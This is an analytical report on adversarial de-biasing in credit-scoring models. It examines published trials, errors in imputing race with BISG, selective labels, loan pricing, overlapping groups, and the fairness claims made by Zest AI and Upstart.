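The results for each dataset are hard to reconcile with a 13.90 percent loss of profit. Profit is in cents per euro and the equalized-odds gap in percentage points.

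| Dataset | Profit, ordinary models | Profit, adversary | Gap, ordinary models | Gap, adversary | Gap, prejudice remover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 4.92 | 5.02 | 19.8 | 19.0 | 20.9 |
| Benelux | 6.59 | 6.70 | 27.4 | 24.5 | 22.8 |
| Taiwan | 6.43 | 8.92 | 8.7 | 22.6 | 8.8 |
| UK | 1.80 | 1.81 | 21.4 | 16.2 | 24.3 |
| PAKDD | 1.39 | 0.79 | 40.7 | 16.9 | 25.1 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 4.06 | 4.38 | 14.3 | 5.1 | 14.5 |
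| Home Credit | 3.67 | 3.71 | 24.4 | 24.6 | 13.6 |

Profit with the adversary is higher than the baseline in six of the seven datasets, and the seven percentage changes average to a gain of about 1 percent. Kozodoi and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. They may have averaged percentages over individual runs, where a few runs with very low baseline profits could dominate the result.

The baseline is also a poor comparison for the adversarial method. It averages the results of four kinds of model, some of which may suit a dataset badly, while the adversarial method uses only a neural network. On the Taiwanese data, the ordinary models had an average AUC of 0.753 and the adversarial model had 0.792. The higher profit there may come from the kind of model rather than from de-biasing. A fairer test would compare the same network with and without its adversary.

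Under the published profit formula, a lender that approved everyone in the UK dataset, where only 4 percent default, would earn 24.5 cents per euro. The ordinary models earned 1.8 cents while approving 55 percent. Either the study used cutoffs far from the most profitable ones, or its calculation differs from the formula. Either way, −13.90 percent is a weak basis for predicting what a real lender would lose.

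The fairness results vary just as much. On Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of 150,000 borrowers, the adversary reduced the equalized-odds gap by almost two thirds and slightly improved both AUC and profit. On the Taiwan dataset it more than doubled the gap. Although the prejudice remover has the better average, the adversary left a smaller gap than it did in four datasets and a larger one in three. Kozodoi and colleagues do not report how much the results varied across the five fits, which matters because the method is unstable.

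### Do results for age carry over to race?

The percentages probably do not generalize. Kozodoi and colleagues split the age groups at 25 because earlier research on one of the credit datasets had found the largest disparity at that age, so the gaps between groups may be wider than they would be with an arbitrary split.

Judging by the Federal Reserve's findings, credit-bureau data also predict age better than race. An adversary trained on race might therefore have less information to remove from a model that uses only bureau data, though adding addresses or schooling could change that. Lenders usually know an applicant's date of birth but have to estimate race, so the adversary's race labels are less accurate. The accuracy lost by enforcing parity depends on the difference in default rates between groups, which is not the same for age as for race.

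### Race in US credit-bureau data

The most relevant tests for race come from FinRegLab, a US non-profit research organisation. Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, used a nationally representative sample of credit-bureau records from 2009 to 2017. They built ordinary credit models without protected attributes, then asked technology companies to find less discriminatory alternatives. Minority status was imputed. About 20 percent of people in the sample were in the minority group, and their default rate was about 10 percentage points higher than everyone else's, the same difference as in the example above.

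Three of the approaches automated the search:

- Joint optimisation, which the researchers built themselves, adds a penalty on the difference in average scores between the groups.
- A second approach combines joint optimisation with adversarial de-biasing.
- A third tries many combinations of inputs and model settings without using protected attributes, so that a separate team can compare the resulting models for accuracy and fairness.

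At a cutoff of 20 percent predicted default risk, the original boosted-tree models approved about 56 percent of minority applicants and 78 percent of others, an approval ratio of 0.72. The automated methods typically raised the ratio by about 10 points and lowered AUC by about 2.5 points. The table shows, in percentage points, how the fairest model from each of the three approaches changed the results. A false approval is a loan to someone who then defaults.

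| | Boosted trees | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Minority approval rate | +10, +11, +20 | +21, +10, +22 |
| Approval rate for others | +2, 0, +8 | +6, +3, +2 |
| Minority false approval rate | +7, +8, +16 | +15, +7, +8 |

More minority applicants got loans, including more who could not repay them. Blattner and colleagues did not estimate profit, so a lender would need to use its own costs to work out whether the extra interest would cover the extra defaults.

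Part of the improvement in the approval ratio may come from approving more applicants. The cutoff stayed at 20 percent while approvals rose, and the ratio tends to rise with the number of approvals, reaching 1 when a lender approves everyone. A lender could have raised the ratio somewhat by loosening the cutoff on its original model. Comparing the models at equal approval volumes would separate the effect of de-biasing from the effect of approving more applicants.

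Full parity reduced predictive performance far more. One approach also produced two logistic regressions with an approval ratio close to 1, but their AUC was only 0.65.

We can't tell from these results how much the adversary contributed, because the second approach combined it with joint optimisation and the report doesn't separate the results by approach. The companies' own models provide more direct evidence. Two companies used adversarial de-biasing or something close to it, and their alternative models were about as accurate and fair as those from the researchers' joint optimisation, which uses a direct penalty. No automated method was best for every model and fairness measure, perhaps because each optimised for a different measure.

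Traditional fixes did worse. Dropping the inputs that contributed most to the disparity usually reduced accuracy and did little for fairness. Reweighing had almost no effect, though it had worked well in Kozodoi and colleagues' study. Blattner and colleagues suggest this was because it used only four different weights. But standard reweighing with two groups and two outcomes always has four weights, including in Kozodoi and colleagues' study, so the explanation is probably incomplete.

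The researchers then raised the minority share of applicants to about 30 percent and the difference in default rates to 15 points. All the models became less accurate and less fair, but the alternatives kept their advantage over the originals. When the companies searched again on the new data, two automated approaches raised minority approvals by 16 and 12 points. When the companies had to predict group membership because the new data lacked protected attributes, the gains were 13 and 4 points, and reaching the same level of fairness lowered AUC by a further 1 to 2 points. One company's narrower search may partly explain the smaller gains.

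### Mortgages and gender

Parity can require little sacrifice when groups repay at similar rates. In *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (July 2026), Fang, Chen and Ansell matched US mortgage applications, which record gender, to Freddie Mac repayment data, producing a final sample of 9,195 loans from 2018. Among women, 93.1 percent avoided falling 90 days behind, compared with 93.2 percent of men, so the parity bound is only about 0.1 percentage points.

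In one study, researchers trained logistic regressions five times with a cutoff of 0.5, using direct fairness constraints rather than an adversary. The average AUC was 0.724 both with and without the parity constraint, and 0.722 under equalized odds. The parity constraint left almost no gap between men and women, but the researchers did not report the gap without the constraint, so it may already have been small.

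Across runs, accuracy averaged 71.9 percent with a standard deviation of 9.8 points, while the standard deviation of AUC was only 0.011. Runs with similar AUCs can therefore produce very different decisions for applicants.

Rejected women were also generally further from approval than rejected men, even in the model that satisfied parity. Fang and colleagues measured this distance by calculating how much each rejected person would have to change their income, debts or other adjustable inputs to be approved. Approval rates don't capture this difference, and its size varied widely between runs. Penalising it during training more than halved it, with little effect on AUC. Training against an adversary that sees only the score does not directly target this difference.

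### A 2026 result that does not add up

*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (2026) reports one of the most favourable results for adversarial de-biasing. The preprint covers 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe, of which 15.2 percent ended in default within 12 months. It estimates group membership from surnames and postal codes and tests the models on a fifth of the data.

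| Model | Method | AUC | Approval ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | None | 0.734 | 0.67 |
| Logistic regression | Reweighing | 0.723 | 0.85 |
| Boosted trees | None | 0.783 | 0.61 |
| Boosted trees | Adversarial de-biasing | 0.765 | 0.84 |
| Neural network | None | 0.792 | 0.58 |
| Neural network | Reject option | 0.774 | 0.81 |

Gaining 23 points of approval ratio for 1.8 points of AUC would be a better trade than Blattner and colleagues typically found, but several of the preprint's figures contradict one another. It says that the original logistic regression approved 11.4 percent of the disadvantaged group and 17.1 percent of everyone else, or about 16 percent of applicants overall. Since about 85 percent of applicants repaid, the model's accuracy could be at most 31 percent, even if it approved only repayers (16 percent of applicants) and rejected every defaulter (15 percent).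 The preprint reports an accuracy of 78.5 percent. It also says that the model approved more than half of the creditworthy applicants in each group, which would be at least 45 percent of all applicants.

The approval rates could actually be rates of predicted default, which would make the accuracy figure possible. But then the model would favour the group with the lower rate, reversing the disparity.

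Other details in the preprint also raise doubts. The Brier score is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, so lower is better. The preprint describes a score of 0.162 as good calibration, but giving every applicant the same 15.2 percent probability of default would score 0.129. According to the text, the models did not use group membership, yet the logistic regression has a coefficient for it.

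The preprint also does not explain how the adversary was used to train the boosted trees. It describes an adversary that takes the predictor's learned representation as input, which boosted trees do not have, and it mentions no workaround like that of Grari and colleagues. Each method was also paired with a different kind of model, so even correct figures could not show which method works best. Until the author resolves these problems, the result is weak evidence.

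### What the trials leave untested

None of these studies compares the same predictor with and without an adversary on US lending data, using race as the protected attribute and profit as one of the outcomes. Kozodoi and colleagues measured profit, but their protected attribute was age and their baseline was mismatched. Blattner and colleagues used race but didn't measure profit or the adversary's separate effect. Their charts also show individual models, without indicating how much the results would change if the companies retrained them.

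Kozodoi and colleagues list the ability to handle several protected attributes at once as an advantage of adversarial de-biasing, but the trials did not test this either, since each de-biased for one attribute at a time. A model made fairer by race could become less fair by age or sex. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) calls for research into the related question of whether the loss of accuracy falls mainly on particular subgroups.

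The trials mostly test approval decisions, but lenders also use scores to set interest rates and credit limits. Two groups can have equal approval rates at one cutoff while one of them pays more for its loans.

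## Which features of lending make it fail?

Adversarial de-biasing can equalise scores between groups in its training data and still leave real applicants with unequal loans. US lenders usually have to guess applicants' race, and they see repayment only from the applicants they approve. They also turn scores into approvals, interest rates and credit limits, which can differ between groups even when average scores are the same.

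### Guessing race from a name and an address

The ban on asking about race in non-mortgage lending has a few exceptions. Lenders may ask as part of a self-test of their own compliance, according to *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)*, guidance from the FDIC, a US banking regulator. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) notes that lenders may also invite applicants to volunteer their race, but only for compliance checks. In 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, told small-business lenders to collect the information, but KPMG (2026) reports that the agency has since narrowed that rule.

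Without the true attribute, the adversary has to train on imputed race. The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census data on surnames and neighbourhoods:

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s)·P(g | r) / the sum of P(r′ | s)·P(g | r′) over all races r′.

P(r | s) is the share of people with surname s who belong to race r, and P(g | r) is the share of people of race r who live in area g. Suppose 40 percent of people with a certain surname are Black and 60 percent are white, and an area is home to 3 of every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 of every 100,000 white Americans. The products P(r | s) × P(g | r) for Black and white are in the ratio 0.4 × 3 to 0.6 × 1, or 2 to 1, so BISG gives a person with that surname in that area a 67 percent probability of being Black.

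The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) notes that broad racial categories can break this assumption. An Asian American named Gupta, for example, is more likely than other Asian Americans to live in the eastern United States.

BISG is right for about 85 percent of Florida voters, according to *STRATA* (2025), but it does poorly for Black borrowers. In *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors*, Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2023) tested it on small-business owners who had received pandemic loans and reported their race. For every Black owner it identified correctly, it made more than two errors, either missing a Black owner or labelling someone else as Black. Many Black and white Americans share surnames, a legacy of slavery, so a surname often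 reveals little about race.

### What random errors do to the gap

Suppose the lender gives each borrower the most likely group as a label. Let PPV be the share of people labelled B who really belong to Group B, and NPV the share of people labelled A who really belong to Group A. The true approval rates are m_A and m_B. If labelling errors are unrelated to the score within each race, the mislabelled people are typical of their true group, and the approval rates by label are

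labelled A: NPV·m_A + (1 − NPV)·m_B

labelled B: (1 − PPV)·m_A + PPV·m_B.

Subtracting the second from the first gives

measured gap = (PPV + NPV − 1) × true gap.

*Noise-tolerant fair classification* (Lamy, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) proved an equivalent result. The shrinkage can be large. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) imputed race for 1.85 million North Carolina voters with a version of BISG that also uses first names. 73.9 percent of the people it labelled Black were Black, and 89.6 percent of the rest were not. The multiplier is therefore 0.63, and a true gap of 20 percentage points would appear as 12.7.

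The formula applies at every cutoff. If the two labelled groups have identical score distributions, the two real groups do too, unless PPV + NPV is 1, in which case the labels carry no information. An adversary can therefore produce true parity from inaccurate labels if the label errors are random and training removes the measured gap completely.

If some gap remains, the lender has to apply a stricter limit. Lamy and colleagues multiply the permitted gap by the same factor, 0.63, so with these labels a lender that wants a true gap below 5 points needs a measured gap below 3.2. The penalty also has to be heavier, because these labels give the adversary only about 40 percent (0.63 squared) of the information that true labels would. For equalized odds, the lender has to measure PPV and NPV separately among repayers and defaulters.

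### When errors follow the neighbourhood

Errors in imputed race are often not random, because address affects both the imputation and the score. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with 100 applicants from each of two groups. In Group A, 70 live in a high-income neighbourhood and 30 in a low-income one, and in Group B the numbers are reversed. The lender approves everyone in the high-income neighbourhood and nobody in the low-income one, so the true gap in approval rates is 40 percentage points. If an analyst labels everyone in the high-income neighbourhood A and everyone in the low-income one B, the measured gap is 100 points.

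The opposite error is more dangerous for adversarial training. Suppose the lender approves the following numbers instead.

| Neighbourhood | Group A approved | Group B approved | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-income | 48 of 70 | 12 of 30 | 60 of 100 |
| Low-income | 24 of 30 | 36 of 70 | 60 of 100 |
| Both | 72 of 100 | 48 of 100 | 120 of 200 |

The measured gap is zero, but the true gap is 24 points. Replacing the labels with probabilities doesn't help, because everyone in a neighbourhood has the same probability of belonging to Group B. A predictor could reach a measured gap of zero during training by raising scores in the low-income neighbourhood, which helps the people labelled B whether or not they belong to Group B.

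Greenwald and colleagues describe the same mechanism in a theoretical model of regulated lenders. To satisfy a regulator who uses BISG, lenders favour applicants with a high imputed probability of being Black. Among applicants with the same imputed probability, the gap between Black and non-Black applicants does not change.

Their data on about 12,000 applicants to an online loan marketplace are consistent with this model. The approval gap was 1.3 points with BISG and 2.3 points when they inferred race from LinkedIn photographs, but random errors in the BISG labels could explain most of the difference. In the pandemic-loan data, BISG labels had a correlation of 0.52 with self-reported race. If BISG labels about the right number of people as Black, that correlation equals the multiplier in the error formula, and BISG would show a true gap of 2.3 points as 1.2.

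Stronger evidence links the errors to income. Greenwald and colleagues found that BISG wrongly labelled people as Black more often in poorer areas and missed Black borrowers more often in richer ones. A lender that uses these labels to de-bias its model may therefore help Black applicants in richer areas least.

Xin and colleagues show that neighbourhood errors can outweigh random ones. They matched voters to average car-insurance premiums for their postal code, age and sex. Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than white voters' when race was self-reported, and $3.42 higher when it was imputed. Random mislabelling alone would have reduced the gap to $1.71. The effect is probably weaker in lending, because these premiums depended only on postal code, age and sex, while credit scores also depend on each person's own record.

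The measured gaps between groups also depend on how analysts use the probabilities. Chen and colleagues estimated race from address alone for about 17 million mortgage applications and compared the results with self-reported race. Assigning each applicant to a group only when the probability passed a threshold overstated the gaps, while splitting each applicant between groups in proportion to the probabilities understated them. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the share of applicants left unassigned from 6.5 to 63 percent.

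### Repairing the measurement

The best available correction is to compare people with different surnames who live in the same area. Suppose two surnames are equally common there. People with the first have an 80 percent probability of being Black and an approval rate of 50 percent. People with the second have a 20 percent probability of being Black and an approval rate of 62 percent. If surname affects approval only through race, a 60-point difference in the probability of being Black produces a 12-point difference in approvals, so the full racial gap is 12 / 0.6 = 20 points. Counting each applicant as partly Black and partly not, in proportion to these probabilities, would give a gap of only about 7 points.

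McCartan and colleagues built this idea into a method called BIRDiE. They tested it on party registration in North Carolina, where the true gap between Black and white voters in registering as Democrats was 54.6 percentage points. The proportional method gave an estimate of 24.1 points, and BIRDiE gave 48.5. Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer (2025), all affiliated with the company Stratyfy, developed a simpler regression version in *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race*. On partly simulated mortgage data from Los Angeles, it reduced the typical error in the Black–white approval ratio from 10.6 to 2.2 percentage points. They also adjusted the race probabilities for income, so the improvement is not due to the regression alone.

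The repair fails if surname is related to approval for some other reason, such as differences between ethnic groups within one broad racial category. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) shows that an analyst who has only imputed race can generally calculate only a range for the true gap, unless they make further assumptions.

These methods measure the gap in a set of decisions, but they don't give the adversary a correct label for each borrower. A sample of borrowers who report their own race would provide correct labels, and it might not need to be large, since Beutel and colleagues improved fairness with 500 labelled records. But the people who answer may differ from those who don't, and permission to collect data on race for a compliance check may not cover using it to train a model.

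### Learning only from approved borrowers

A lender never finds out whether the people it rejected would have repaid. This problem, known as selective labels, distorts any fairness criterion that depends on the true outcome. Suppose Groups A and B each have 100 applicants who would repay, 60 with strong credit files and 40 with thin ones. In the past, the lender approved all 100 in Group A but was much stricter about thin files in Group B.

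| Applicants who would repay | Group A | Group A, approved in the past | Group B | Group B, approved in the past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong file | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Thin file | 40 | 40 | 40 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 100 | 75 |

A new model that approves only strong files satisfies equal opportunity, because it approves 60 percent of good applicants in each group. But among the past borrowers in the lender's records who repaid, it would approve 60 percent of Group A (60 of 100) and 80 percent of Group B (60 of 75). The adversary learns that a repayer with a high score is more likely to belong to Group B than one with a low score, and training penalises the predictor for this.

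Suppose training lowers Group B's scores until the model approves only 45 of the group's strong files. In the records, the rate is then 60 percent for both groups, but the model actually approves 60 percent of good applicants in Group A and 45 percent in Group B. De-biasing has created a 15-point gap against the group that the lender had already treated more harshly.

*Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) proves that a model adjusted to be fair among past borrowers remains unfair among all applicants when past decisions gave one group more benefit of the doubt than the other. In a simulation of 100,000 loan applicants, Kallus and Zhou set a separate cutoff for each group so that past borrowers who repaid would be approved at the same rate in both. At every such rate between 58 and 95 percent, the cutoffs were unfair to the disadvantaged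 group among all applicants.

Kallus and Zhou found the same pattern in New York police records. They trained a model to choose whom to search for weapons and adjusted it so that, among people the police had stopped, it targeted 11 percent of innocent people in every racial group. They estimated that among the city's residents, it would target 11 percent of innocent white people, 14 percent of innocent Black people and 20 percent of innocent white Hispanic people. They adjusted cutoffs rather than training an adversary, but an equalized-odds adversary learns from the same kind of records and so has the same problem.

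Their repair gives more weight to the kinds of borrower whom the lender seldom approved. In the example, each of the 15 thin-file repayers in Group B would count as 40/15, or about 2.7 people, which restores the true proportions. This works only if the lender kept its rejected applications and based its past decisions only on facts in its records. If a loan officer also relied on an unrecorded impression of the applicant, the weights will be wrong. They also can't help if the lender approved no thin files in Group B.

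*Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) notes that most fair-learning methods do not adjust for selective labels. *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback* (2024) takes an exploration-based approach, approving some applicants the model would normally reject to observe the outcomes that would otherwise be missing. But the extra defaults hurt the lender and some of the borrowers.

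The lack of repayment data on rejected applicants affects demographic parity less than equalized odds, because a demographic parity adversary needs only scores and group labels and can train on rejected applicants too. The predictor still learns repayment from approved borrowers alone. Equalized odds also assumes that recorded defaults are a fair measure of risk. If one group defaulted more often because lenders had charged it higher interest, equalized odds would allow the new scores to reflect that difference.

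### Cutoffs, interest rates and credit limits

A small difference in average scores can become a large difference in approvals. Suppose scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, and Group B's average is 0.2 standard deviations lower. A cutoff that approves 50 percent of Group A approves 42 percent of Group B, for an approval ratio of 0.84. A stricter cutoff that approves 20 percent of Group A approves 15 percent of Group B, and the ratio falls to 0.74.

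The law firm Relman Colfax, acting as an independent monitor, tested Upstart's lending model on applicants from early 2021. In its report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021), the differences between groups in average predicted risk and average interest rate were all below the firm's warning level of 0.3 standard deviations. But the approval rate for Black applicants was less than 90 percent of the rate for white applicants, which triggered a warning.

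A lender can approve equal shares of two groups and still charge them different prices. The next table shows 100 applicants from each group at a lender with a cutoff of 0.80.

| Score | Offer | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 8% interest, $10,000 limit | 50 | 20 |
| 0.85 | 16% interest, $4,000 limit | 20 | 50 |
| 0.70 | Rejected | 0 | 30 |
| 0.60 | Rejected | 30 | 0 |

Both groups have an average score of 0.825 and an approval rate of 70 percent. But approved borrowers in Group A pay 10.3 percent interest on average and have a limit of about $8,300, while those in Group B pay 13.7 percent and have a limit of about $5,700. If the lender raised its cutoff to 0.90, it would approve 50 percent of Group A and 20 percent of Group B.

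A strong adversary given the whole score would detect these differences, but a penalty on average scores or an adversary given only decisions at the current cutoff would not. Full parity in the score is still not enough if the price depends on other things. Upstart's model, for example, also predicts early repayment, and rejects applicants whose calculated interest rate exceeds what its partner banks allow. The best fix is to give the adversary the final price and limit as well as the score, and to test approvals at several cutoffs.

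It is also unclear what a fair price is. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) tested whether 79,251 personal loans from a US online lender were equally profitable across groups. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7 percent a year, compared with 8.3 to 8.8 percent for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to women returned 9.1 percent, compared with 8.3 percent for men. By this test, women paid too much for their risk and Black borrowers paid too little. Coots and colleagues traced the differences to a model that overestimated women's risk and underestimated that of Black borrowers, although they had to build their own version of the model because the lender withheld its risk score.

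An adversary that equalised loan prices across racial groups could widen the difference in returns, because Black borrowers in this sample already had cheap loans relative to their risk. Coots and colleagues would instead correct the risk estimates by adding race and sex as inputs, which fair-lending law forbids. Borrowers' race was estimated using BISG, so the true differences may be larger or smaller.

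### Small and overlapping groups

Parity by race and parity by sex can both hold while Black women do much worse than everyone else.

| Approved | Black applicants | White applicants | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 40 of 100 | 260 of 400 | 300 of 500 |
| Men | 80 of 100 | 220 of 400 | 300 of 500 |
| Both | 120 of 200 | 480 of 800 | 600 of 1,000 |

A lender could approve 60 percent of Black applicants, white applicants, women and men, but only 40 percent of Black women. One adversary for race and another for sex would find no disparity. The approval rate for Black women is 40 points lower than for Black men, while the rate for white women is 10 points higher than for white men. These gaps cancel out in the overall rates for women and men because there are more white applicants.

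Training one adversary on combined groups, as AIF360 does, could reveal the pattern, but small groups make this difficult. With 100 applicants and a true approval rate of 60 percent, chance alone can put the observed rate anywhere from about 50 to 70 percent. Imputation adds errors too. Upstart estimated sex from first names and race from BISG, so it could mislabel a Black woman's sex or race. Relman Colfax did not test outcomes for Native American or multiracial applicants because BISG is too unreliable for those groups.

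There is little evidence on how often lending models produce such patterns. When Coots and colleagues compared profits by race and sex together, they found that loans to men earned less than loans to women within every racial group, which matched the results for race and sex separately.

Protecting more groups also forces a lender to choose between them. In an example from Relman Colfax, a new model raises the approval ratio for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 but lowers the ratio for women from 0.99 to 0.98. A rule against lowering any group's ratio would block the change, but Relman Colfax would allow it because the ratio for women stays above the firm's warning level of 0.90.

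### When the applicants or the economy change

A model that cancels one group difference with another depends on both differences staying the same. The toy model with financial strength u and a pure proxy p had a weighted sum of 0.4u − 0.4p + 0.6. It achieved parity because u and p were each 1 higher on average in Group A. Suppose a new advertising campaign attracts different applicants, and the average difference in p falls to 0.5. The proxy now offsets only half of the difference in u, so Group A's average sum is 0.2 higher than Group B's. At a cutoff that approves half of Group B, the unchanged model approves 61 percent of Group A, and the approval ratio falls from 1 to 0.81.

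Demographic parity depends only on the applicants' inputs, so a recession leaves it intact unless those inputs change. Equalized odds also depends on who repays, so it can fail even when every application stays the same. Suppose each group has 80 people who would repay, and the model approves 50 of them in each group. A factory then closes, and 16 of the approved people in Group B lose their jobs and default. The model has now approved 34 of Group B's 64 repayers, or 53 percent, compared with 63 percent in Group A.

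In FinRegLab's tests, models became less fair when researchers simulated a change in the mix of applicants, which suggests that a real change could have the same effect. Lending decisions can also change the pool of applicants. Fang and colleagues point out that a rejection may deprive people of the cash they need to improve their credit, and that the lender's decisions determine which outcomes it can use to train its next model.

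Parity is easier to maintain than equalized odds, because new applications immediately supply the scores and imputed groups needed to check it. A lender can check approval ratios every month and retrain when they drift. To check equalized odds, the lender has to wait a year or more to learn who defaulted, and conditions may have changed again by then.

### When approval harms the borrower

A loan that ends in default can leave the borrower with debt collectors and a damaged credit record. Let b be the benefit to a borrower of a loan they repay, and c the harm from one they don't. A borrower who repays with probability p gains on average only if

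p·b > (1 − p)·c, or p > c / (b + c).

If a default does three times as much harm as a repaid loan does good, the break-even repayment rate is 75 percent. Suppose de-biasing leads a lender to approve 100 more people in Group B. If 78 of them repay, the group gains 78 − 3 × 22 = 12 units of benefit. If only 65 repay, it loses 40. So whether more approvals help depends on who receives them. If the results of Zhang and colleagues' census experiment were loan decisions, they would fall far short of the break-even repayment rate.

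The main counterargument is that a low score does not prove that a borrower is unlikely to repay. Past lenders may have rejected so many people in a group that the model has little evidence about those who would have repaid. Coots and colleagues found that a model can overestimate the risk of a whole group. Even a borrower with a fairly high risk of default may be better off with the bank's loan if the alternative is a more expensive loan elsewhere.

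Fairness rules can also hurt borrowers by reducing lending. *Protecting the Protected Group* (2019) describes how this can happen when a lender has to ignore group membership. Suppose a fact on the application indicates a 67 percent chance of repayment in one group and 33 percent in the other, and the groups are equally large. A lender that requires a 60 percent chance would approve the first group's applicants if it knew which group each applicant belonged to. Without knowing, it can only use the average of 50 percent, so it rejects everyone. An adversary that removes group information from the scores cannot solve this problem.

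A lender can limit the harm from default by using a second model, trained without an adversary, to estimate how likely the newly approved applicants are to repay. If the estimate is below the borrower's break-even point, the lender can make repayment easier by offering a smaller loan or a lower interest rate. These estimates also rely on data from past borrowers, so the lender has to track how the new loans perform.

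## How do lenders use it, and what have outside reviewers found?

Two US companies, Zest AI and Upstart, say they use adversarial de-biasing on credit models. Outside reviewers have examined Upstart's model and those of some credit card lenders, and found alternative models that seemed to reduce disparities with little loss of accuracy. The reviewers did not report testing adversarial training in either review.

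### Zest AI's design

Zest AI, formerly ZestFinance, sells software for building credit models. Zest AI's *There’s a fix to the problem of biased algorithms in lending* (2019) names adversarial de-biasing as one of the company's techniques and claims that the resulting model is "accurate and fair". *Systems and methods for model fairness* (Kamkar, Van Veen and colleagues, 2021), a patent assigned to the company, gives the details. It covers many variations and does not show which ones lenders use.

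The adversary takes the predictor's score as input, as in the 2018 method. Its training labels can be reported by borrowers or estimated with BISG. The software pretrains both models, then alternates between training them. The predictor minimises L_P − λ·L_A, without the projection that Zhang and colleagues added.

For lenders that want to keep a boosted-tree model or a logistic regression, Kamkar and colleagues describe three workarounds:

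- Train a neural network to imitate the existing model, de-bias the network, then train a new model of the original type to imitate the result.
- Train a new model, F(E(x), x), that takes the existing model's score, E(x), as an extra input.
- Average the existing score with that of a de-biased model.

The first approach gives the lender the kind of model its systems already handle, but the final imitation model is trained without an adversary and may bring back some of the disparity. The third approach blends the scores of the old and de-biased models, so the lender can calculate the effect on average scores in advance. If the old model has a 10-point gap in average scores between groups and the de-biased model has none, a blend with 60 percent weight on the de-biased model has a 4-point gap.

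A lender can use one adversary for each protected attribute, or a single adversary that predicts whether a borrower belongs to any protected group. A single adversary can miss large disparities that offset each other. Suppose Black applicants score 10 points below everyone else and applicants over 62 score 10 points above, and the two groups are equally large and do not overlap. Together they have the same average score as everyone else, so an adversary that responds mainly to averages would detect little difference.

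Lenders can also fix the weights of chosen inputs, or require that the score never falls when a core credit measure improves. These rules limit the cancelling described earlier, because training cannot give an input a negative weight if the lender has ruled that out. They also leave training fewer ways to narrow the gap.

The software trains models with different values of λ and presents them to the lender. For each model, it can report the AUC, the approval ratio, projected profits and losses, and the contribution of each input. The lender chooses a model, or the software selects one using preset criteria.

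A second patent with the same title, *Systems and methods for model fairness* (2024), claims a system that repeats the training until the model meets a fairness threshold and then releases it for use. Because results vary between runs, a model can pass such a threshold by luck.

### What the companies claim

In March 2019 ZestFinance announced that its new fairness software, ZAML Fair, would put more than 172,000 minority families into new homes. The company projected this figure from tests by several unnamed mortgage lenders (ZestFinance, 2019). From the same tests, it concluded that the software would eliminate 70 percent of the national gap in mortgage approval rates between Hispanic and white borrowers, and more than 40 percent of the gap between Black and white borrowers.

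The announcement gives no approval rates, loan volumes or repayment results, so readers cannot reproduce the figure. To reach a national total, the company had to assume that other lenders would get similar results and that the gap would close because lenders approved more minority applicants, not fewer white ones.

The figure may not reflect adversarial training. The announcement describes software that ranks inputs by how much they contribute to biased outcomes and then reduces their influence, but it does not mention an adversary. The company had filed its first patent application for the adversarial method the day before the announcement, so the product may have used both methods.

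*In AI-based lending, is there an accuracy vs. fairness tradeoff?* (American Banker, 2024) reports Zest AI's claim that its software had helped lenders increase approvals by 49 percent for Latino applicants, 41 percent for Black applicants and 40 percent for women, with no increase in risk. The article gives no figure for white applicants or men, so the effect on fairness is unknown. If the approval rate rose by 41 percent for Black applicants but by 50 percent for white applicants, a Black-to-white approval ratio of 0.80 would fall to 0.75.

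Verity Credit Union reported making 177 percent more loans to Black borrowers in its first year with a Zest AI model, but some of that growth may come from a rise in applications. Upstart said its model approves 116 percent more Black applicants than a more traditional model would, at interest rates 36 percent lower. These comparisons are between a whole new model and an older approach, so they don't isolate any effect of adversarial de-biasing.

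### Upstart's adjuster

Upstart runs a platform that prices and approves consumer loans for partner banks. Its paper *The Power of Adversarial Debiasing* describes a two-stage method called the Universal LDA (less discriminatory alternative). Upstart first trains its main model for accuracy alone and freezes its predictions. It then trains a second model, the adjuster, to change those predictions just enough to stop an adversary from detecting the protected attribute.

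The company's account contains no formula, but one objective that fits the description is

average of (S′ − S)² − λ·L_A,

where S is the main model's score, S′ is the adjusted score and L_A is the adversary's loss. In the two-district example, the main model gives northerners 0.91 and southerners 0.74. Under a heavy penalty, the adjuster would subtract 0.085 from every northern score and add 0.085 to every southern one, so that everyone scored 0.825.

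This design makes the adjustment easy to inspect because Upstart can compare S with S′ for any applicant. In the example, comparing them would show that the adjustment depends only on district. Upstart also claims that the method runs faster than standard adversarial de-biasing, is easier to apply to new products and balances accuracy and fairness better.

Another possible advantage, which Upstart does not mention, is that it could train the adjuster on rejected applicants as well as borrowers, because an objective like the one above requires inputs, scores and group labels but no repayment records. This would help if the goal is demographic parity. The drawback is that the adjuster is trained to stay close to the main model's predictions rather than to borrowers' actual repayment, so it reproduces the main model's mistakes.

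The account omits test results, the fairness criterion, the size of the penalty and the source of the adversary's labels. It treats the adversary's failure as a sign that the scores are unbiased, but a weak adversary can fail even when the scores are biased.

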